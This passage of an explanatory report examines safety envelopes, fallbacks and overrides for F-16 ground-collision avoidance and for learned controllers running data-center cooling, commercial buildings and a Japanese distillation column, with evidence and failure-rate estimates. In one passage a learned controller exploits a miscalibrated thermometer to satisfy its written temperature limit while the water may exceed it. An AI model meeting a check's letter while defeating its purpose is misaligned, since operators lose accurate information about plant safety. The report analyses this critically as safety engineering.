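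Published effectiveness figures are estimates of how many past accidents the system would have prevented, not success rates measured in service. Griffin and colleagues write that the tests showed the system would effectively prevent every earlier F-16 crash of this type that happened with the landing gear up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the preventable share at 98%.

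### Aircraft and pilots saved

The best-documented save happened over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot, reproduces a detailed account in *In the Seat With AGCAS* (2016). The aircraft was in a 55° dive at 10,800 feet when the instructor radioed a second order to recover. Just under two seconds later, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS began the recovery. Hobbs and colleagues write that the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had been losing about 1,000 feet a second, so a recovery that started three seconds later would probably have failed. Lockheed Martin reports that the pilot woke during the pull-up and pulled harder, which may account for some of the remaining height.

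Because the system acts so late, a recovery with an unconscious pilot is good evidence that it prevented a crash. An earlier intervention would be weaker evidence, since pilots sometimes wake up in time. NOWnews describes a Taiwanese pilot who passed out in December 2025 in an F-16V without the system. The aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet, but he regained consciousness after repeated calls from another pilot and landed safely.

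The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives the highest total, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The head of its Israeli division gave the same numbers in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report that Israel will install the system on its F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and an earlier laboratory article, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The totals probably differ because they date from different times. The laboratory's page is undated and parts of Lockheed Martin's are from about 2019, so it's unclear when the last save happened.

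None of these sources gives a rate of saves per flight hour, but it can be roughly estimated. Air Combat Command reports that more than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016. If 600 aircraft each flew 300 hours a year, the figure Griffin and colleagues use for older F-16s, they would fly about 2.2 million hours in twelve years. That would be about one save per 180,000 hours. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since fleets change and other air forces also fly the system.

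The totals also leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. Calculating one would require the air force to publish a list of every ground collision by an equipped F-16, including those in which the system was off or inactive.

### Unwanted activations

The only published rate of unwanted recoveries comes from a pilot in the air force's 422nd Test Squadron, whom Jaros quotes without naming. He reports three in 1,000 hours of flying by the whole squadron. If such events are independent, that count is consistent with rates from one per 110 hours to one per 1,600. The figure is also anecdotal, and a test squadron may fly differently from ordinary units.

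If the rate held across the fleet, there would be about 540 unwanted recoveries for every save, or between 110 and 1,600 allowing for chance. Pilots evidently tolerate this. An unwanted recovery is brief, and another test pilot quoted by Jaros says that pilots can easily cancel one when they recognize it. He attributes the few he has encountered to formation flying and steep or hard manoeuvring.

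Early complaints often concerned strafing, in which a pilot dives at a ground target while firing. The squadron pilot says that flying too slow and shallow, or very fast and steep, will trigger a recovery. A slow aircraft can't pull as many g, and a shallow approach brings it closer to the ground by the time it stops firing. In one case, rising terrain beyond the target triggered the recovery. The pilot may have been in no danger, but the predicted straight-ahead recovery would have passed too close to the slope.

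Letting pilots cancel a recovery also has a drawback, because even a brief override can lose a lot of height. A page from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes NASA's Mark Skoog on early tests in which the pilot could always override the system. Overriding it for 0.3 seconds during a pull-up made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more height. In the invented 50° dive, the aircraft descends 230 feet in 0.3 seconds even if the pilot does nothing to steepen the dive. Skoog's team concluded that total override reduced the protection. Lockheed Martin's description of the current system still includes an override.

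The test and service records differ a good deal in which failures they could reveal:

| Evidence | Exposure | Published result | Failures that would be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests to 2010 | 141 hours, 103 flights | 1,670 recoveries, no failures | Late, missing and unwanted recoveries |
| One test squadron | 1,000 hours | 3 unwanted recoveries | Unwanted recoveries that pilots reported |
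| Air force service | About 2 million hours (estimate) | 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved | Missed recoveries that ended in a crash |

In service, a faulty integrity monitor or an error in the terrain map could go unnoticed for years if the aircraft never needed a recovery when the fault mattered. Researchers could record every switch in the laboratory tests of learned controllers, but those tests were short.

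### If the pilot were a neural network

An engineer who replaced the pilot with a learned controller could keep Auto GCAS's trajectory prediction and terrain check, since neither depends on who is flying. The rule for who gets control when something may be wrong would need more thought. When Auto GCAS can't confirm that it is working properly, it leaves control with the pilot, which is reasonable when the pilot is trained and usually conscious. A Simplex design instead gives control to the fallback when it can't confirm that the plant will stay recoverable. Switching to that rule wouldn't be enough, because a pull-up based on a faulty map or in close formation can itself cause an accident. The aircraft would need another fallback that works without the failed part.

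The envelope also covers only one kind of accident. Griffin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of operational US F-16 flight mishaps to mid-air collisions, which need a separate system, Auto ACAS. A learned controller could fail in ways neither system checks for, such as letting the aircraft run out of fuel.

Pilots may also fly differently once an envelope protects them. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much will fly more aggressively, or use the arrows on the display to judge how close they can get to the ground. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), which followed F-16 pilots during their first year with the system, found that the arrows could change how pilots flew. The networks that learned to control a simulated pendulum while a fallback corrected them became much more dependent on it than the pilots were on Auto GCAS.

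The risk of a crash depends on how often the aircraft needs saving. Suppose one recovery in 560 fails, which is the highest failure rate consistent with the flight tests at 95% confidence. Human pilots, who need a recovery once in 180,000 hours, would then crash about once in 100 million hours. With the same envelope, a learned controller that needed a recovery every 10 hours would crash about once in 5,600 hours.

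## Reports from operating cooling systems and process plants

Learned controllers run cooling systems in data centers and other buildings, and one has controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant since 2022. Almost all public information about these controllers comes from the companies that built or use them, which publish energy savings but only outline the controllers' safety envelopes.

### Google's advisory and autonomous systems

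Google's 2016 system for data center cooling only made recommendations. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors in the data centers. One group of networks predicted energy efficiency, and two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a test on one live data center.

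In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. A person could stop any bad command, so the 40% saving isn't a result for autonomous control. The operators found vetting and carrying out the recommendations too much work and asked for similar savings without it.

The 2018 system sends commands directly to the cooling equipment. It repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

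1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the sensor readings.
2. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions with low confidence and those that break the operators' safety constraints.
4. It sends the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data center.
5. The data center's own control system checks that action against a separate set of constraints, then carries it out.

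Gamble and Gao name eight safety mechanisms:

- Uncertainty estimation, which removes the low-confidence actions
- Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site
- Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- Automatic failover to a "neutral state" after a violation
- Smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes
- Constant communication between the cloud and the site
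- Ordinary rules and heuristics as a backup controller
- Human override at any time

Together these make up a confidence gate, a safety filter, a monitor and a fallback. But Gamble and Gao don't publish the constraints, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the failover starts early enough. In the server hall, a failover that began at 32 °C would let the temperature reach 35 °C, because the fallback takes three minutes to start. Google deliberately restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which suggests some margin, but Gamble and Gao don't give its size.

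Smooth transfer could also use up some of that margin. If a handover in the hall raised the cooling steadily from zero to full over ten minutes, the temperature would rise by 3.3 °C before it began to fall, slightly more than it would rise during the fallback's start-up.

Two layers of checking help most when they can't contain the same mistake. If the same people wrote both lists of limits and forgot the same one, a command that exceeded that limit would pass both checks.

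The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. Gamble and Gao measured energy per unit of cooling against the period before AI control. The 2016 figure uses a different measure, so the lower 2018 figure doesn't mean that the autonomous system saved less. No conventional controller ran over the same period in the 2018 comparison, which makes it harder to separate the effect of learning from other changes.

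### What a local check can test

Gamble and Gao say that the local system has its own constraints but don't specify them. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail for two other buildings. The researchers came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that makes building control systems. The table lists four kinds of check common in industrial control, with their closest equivalents in those buildings.

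| Check | Example in the server hall | Rule in the two buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Cooling must be between 0 and 1 | Chiller water settings must be between 40 and 52 °F at one site |
| Rate of change | Each command may cut cooling by at most 0.2 | Each continuous setting has a largest permitted step |
| Equipment state | No command may rely on a pump that is under repair | Chillers may not cycle on and off more than once every two hours |
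| Freshness | No command may use readings over two minutes old | Earlier readings may fill short gaps, within a set period |

The learned controller's own software applied these rules. Luo and colleagues write that the local building system also had safety checks and could alter a command before passing it to the equipment, but they don't list those checks. The closest published equivalent to a freshness check for Google's data centers is the constant communication between cloud and site, which could reveal a lost connection.

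A command can pass a range check and still be unsafe. Suppose the server hall gets a new command every five minutes, as Google's data centers do, and the local system checks each command only when it arrives. A cooling level of 0.2 is always within the permitted range, but at that level the hall warms by 3.5 °C before the next command. If the hall starts at 24 °C, it reaches 27.5 °C, and the fallback can still recover. If it starts at 28 °C, it reaches 31.5 °C, and would peak at 34.5 °C even if the fallback took over at that point.

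The rate-of-change check doesn't help if the previous cooling level was 0.3. A safe check has to use the current temperature $T$:

$$T + 5\,(1.0 - 1.5u) \le 29.0.$$

At 24 °C any cooling level is acceptable, but the minimum is 0.27 at 26 °C and 0.53 at 28 °C. This rule depends on fresh readings. If a reading of 24 °C is five minutes old and the cooling has failed since, the hall may already be at 29 °C.

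Checks can also hinder recovery. A rate limit on both increases and cuts in cooling would slow an urgent increase, so in the hall the limit should apply only to cuts.

The local system must also respond safely when commands stop arriving. If the valve kept its last setting of 0.2, a hall at 26 °C would pass 32 °C in less than nine minutes. An engineering standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory defines a fail-safe device as one that reaches a safe state and stays there after losing power. For the hall's cooling valve, the safe state is fully open. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, advises that the loss of one controller should not stop a data center's cooling, and recommends redundant controllers or local equipment that can keep working alone.

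Safety depends partly on which component needs the network. NSPE, the US society of professional engineers, warns about AI systems that run on site while the software meant to constrain them runs in the cloud. If the connection drops, the AI keeps making decisions without those constraints. Google's arrangement is safer in this respect because the controller runs in the cloud and the last check happens on site.

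### A field test in two buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their controller on two cooling plants. One served several university buildings, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both plants use chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool water for the air-conditioning. Each test lasted three months. The learned controller and the existing rule-based controller alternated, usually daily, so that both would face similar weather and demand.

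The learned controller used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the university and 13% less in the other building. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the two hours after each handover. Such a comparison is much better evidence of savings than a comparison with past years. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

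*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-center system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source confirming it. Luo and colleagues nearly provide one, since they describe their algorithm as reinforcement learning and say it is similar to the one in Google's data centers.

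Their controller was subject to 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on later measurements. It could guarantee that the command constraints were met by never proposing a command that broke one. For measurements such as water temperature, it had to rely on predictions from ten neural networks. It added the standard deviation of the predictions to their average and compared the sum with the limit.

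Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F, and the networks predict a maximum of 44.6 °F on average. If their standard deviation is 0.3 °F, adding it to the average gives 44.9 °F, so the command passes. If it is 0.6 °F, the total is 45.2 °F, so the controller discards the command. This margin is small, and the controller chose from up to 100,000 candidates at a time, a process that favours candidates with overly optimistic predictions. In 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, it also tried a promising command with an uncertain effect on energy use, because it needed varied data to learn from.

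At first, the networks had a defect that such a margin can't correct. The rule-based controller had issued many of the same commands throughout the historical records, so the networks learned to ignore the commands and predict from the plant's state alone. Their predictions still looked accurate on past data. In the server hall, a network trained only on records with steady two-thirds cooling might predict that the hall will stay at 28 °C with no cooling. Ten such networks could all agree, and a gate based on disagreement would then accept the command.

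Luo and colleagues found the defect by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then reduced the networks' inputs and stopped training on the old controller's records, although they had about ten times as many of these as new records.

Other problems concerned the constraints. Facility managers had never had to write down every limit precisely, and some combinations of limits left no permitted command. Some sensors also used different units from the constraints. If a maximum of 45 °F were compared with a reading in Celsius, water at 20 °C (68 °F) would pass.

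A miscalibrated sensor led to one of the controller's more striking improvements. The thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, which had a limit of 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the supply thermometer would read 45 °F. This saved energy and met the written constraint. But if the supply thermometer was the one in error, the water was at 47 °F. A check that used only that thermometer would have missed the error, just as it would miss a falsified reading.

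The envelope returned control to the existing controller if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted command. Either company could also switch the learned controller off. A building operator then had to turn it back on by hand. Luo and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened, but they show that both controllers sometimes broke the constraints on measurements, at similar rates, partly because some limits were too tight. The fallback therefore had an operating history but was not verified in the Simplex sense.

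The tests also took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they partly missed the hardest conditions. The learned controller saved less when the weather was hot and the equipment was near full capacity, which is also when a fallback has the least spare cooling. Engineers changed the software between the learned controller and the equipment several times during the tests, so the results don't all apply to the same envelope.

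### What operators run now

It is harder to establish what Google runs now. Data Centre Magazine (2026) says DeepMind's networks were deployed across Google's global fleet from 2016 and cut cooling energy by 40%. But Evans and Gao reported that figure for a test at one data center and were only planning a wider rollout. Two years later, Gamble and Gao referred only to "multiple" data centers. The magazine's figures are therefore not good evidence of what Google runs in 2026 or how well it works.

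*AI cooling optimization* (2026), by Uptime Institute, a company that advises data-center operators, calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark. It warns that published savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

Jim Gao, who co-wrote both Google accounts, now runs Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for cooling. The drug company Merck was an early customer. Phaidra reports that four of its controllers were ready to run Merck's chiller plants by April 2022 and were running them an average of 84% of the time by the end of that year. Operators could return a plant to local control whenever they needed to change or add equipment.

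The remaining 16% is useful because other companies rarely publish such a figure. But it isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't separate planned maintenance from hand-backs caused by a bad command.

Phaidra's newer product controls liquid cooling for AI chips. In a large training job, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, a delay of three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller responds to the electrical power going into the racks, so it can act before the coolant warms.

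Phaidra (2026) announced in March that its controller had reduced temperature overshoot by 75–80% compared with a well-tuned conventional controller, in tests on working equipment with the cloud company CoreWeave and others. The response now took less than ten seconds. The announcement doesn't give the number or length of the tests. Phaidra also said that it and CoreWeave were extending the controller throughout CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

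Phaidra's accounts give different temperatures. *Liquid Cooling Agent*, a product page, gives a reduction from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C. *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) gives a reduction from 3–5 °C to less than 0.5 °C for a 100-megawatt cluster. The figures may come from different sites, but the second account, written as an operator's log, doesn't name the site.

Neither the announcement nor the product page describes the controller's limits or fallback. Both refer readers to a white paper that Phaidra wrote with CoreWeave, NVIDIA and Applied Digital, a data-center company. Phaidra's general material does list safeguards: checks on the whole plant and on each piece of equipment, a signal that detects a lost connection, and an operator override. Phaidra's *AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024) adds that the existing local rules check every new setting and take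 over if the connection fails. That account is a fictional operator's diary, so it illustrates the intended design but isn't evidence that the design worked at CoreWeave.

The fallback matters more if operators use the improved control to run coolant warmer, as Phaidra proposes. They currently keep it colder than necessary as a buffer against sudden heat, so smaller temperature spikes would let them raise its temperature and spend less on cooling. Suppose the new controller reduces spikes from 5 °C to 1 °C and an operator therefore raises the coolant temperature by 4 °C. If the controller failed just before a large job and the conventional one took over, the peak would be 4 °C higher than before the upgrade.

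The chips slow themselves down when they get too hot, which gives them some protection independent of the cooling controller. This may save the hardware, but the customer's job would run more slowly. An operator who wanted the fallback to protect performance too would have to keep some of the old buffer.

### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, reports the longest deployment at a named site. Its learned controller runs a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi formerly owned by JSR. Two valves have to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while making the most of waste heat. Conventional controllers couldn't do this well as the weather changed, so operators used to set the valves by hand.

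Engineers trained the controller in a simulator, then compared its decisions with past and live data. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes an intermediate stage in which operators entered the controller's recommended valve settings themselves. The controller then operated the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022.

Yokogawa (2022) reports that the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block operations unless certain conditions hold. The control system also worked with separate emergency shutdown equipment, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. This resembles a safety envelope that predates the learned controller, although engineers would still have to check that its limits cover any new way of operating the column.

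The companies say that "basically, no human intervention was required" during those 35 days. Even if nothing failed in those 840 hours, we could conclude only that the failure rate is at most one per 280 hours, at 95% confidence. Yokogawa (2023) later reported almost a year of operation with no observed problems and 40% less steam use than under manual control. ENEOS Materials then officially adopted the controller. According to Yokogawa's undated case study, it is still in routine use.

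In the case study, several operators phoned a manager during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected. The manager doesn't say what he told them. The operators had a way to intervene but apparently weren't sure when to use it. A written rule, such as a level at which they should always take over, would make an override depend less on an operator's confidence.

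Plant staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. For these valves, normal operation used to mean manual control. One of the project's benefits is that experienced operators no longer have to control the valves around the clock. But if they rarely practise manual control, the fallback may get worse while the learned controller keeps performing well.

Yokogawa seems to have given conflicting accounts of how well the controller handled changes at the plant. Its 2023 announcement says that the same AI model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but its case study says that a new, more stable version began operating after the shutdown, in April 2022. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, the new version ran for most of the year of operation, so that year doesn't show that the original could handle the modifications.

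### What the companies have published

The table summarizes what these accounts reveal about each system. "Not given" means that they don't provide the information, not that no record exists.

| System | Envelope | Fallback | Interventions | Incidents | Independent safety review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Predicted limits, then approval by operators | Operators | Not given | Not given | Not given |
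| Google, 2018 | Eight mechanisms, without the actual limits | On-site rules | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Luo and colleagues' two buildings | 83 constraints and a local check | Existing rule-based controller | Causes but no counts | Constraint violations at a rate similar to the old controller's | Not given |
| Phaidra at Merck | General description | Local control | AI off 16% of the time | Not given | Not given |
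| Phaidra at CoreWeave | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| ENEOS Materials | Existing interlocks and shutdown equipment | Normal plant control | "Basically" none in 35 days | None in almost a year, according to the companies | Not given |

The outsiders involved did not act as safety reviewers. Japan's industry ministry subsidized the ENEOS project under an industrial safety program, and a research firm supported the claim that the project was the first of its kind. Trane and CoreWeave took part in tests of systems in which they had a commercial interest.

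### Why savings don't test the envelope

Energy savings build up over thousands of ordinary hours, so they are little evidence of whether an envelope works in the few minutes when it is needed. Suppose a learned controller cuts the server hall's energy use by 20% over a year, but once turns off the cooling for ten minutes at 28 °C. If the envelope doesn't work, the hall passes 32 °C after four minutes. Ten minutes is about 0.002% of a year, so the failure would barely change the energy figure, and any change would make the savings look slightly better.

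Savings can also come from giving up safety margin, as with warmer coolant. Some of the savings at Google and in Luo and colleagues' buildings didn't, because they came from producing colder water when that took little energy. But the total doesn't show how much came from each source.

High savings are some evidence that an envelope isn't too cautious, because frequent hand-backs to the fallback lower the overall saving. If a controller saves 30% while it runs the plant but the fallback runs it half the time, the overall saving is only about 15%. This inference fails when engineers count only the hours under the learned controller. Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers hour by hour, so frequent hand-backs wouldn't necessarily have reduced their figures.

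Their experiment exercised one part of the envelope, the return to the old controller, though only as a by-product of measuring energy. Alternating daily for three months would return control to the old controller about 45 times in each of the two buildings. If all 90 transfers worked and were independent, the failure rate would be at most about one in 30, at 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues don't report how the transfers went, and the transfers were planned and took place with the plant in a normal state. To test the failover, operators would have to cut the connection or force a bad command on a hot day with the equipment near full load, then record how far the temperature rose.
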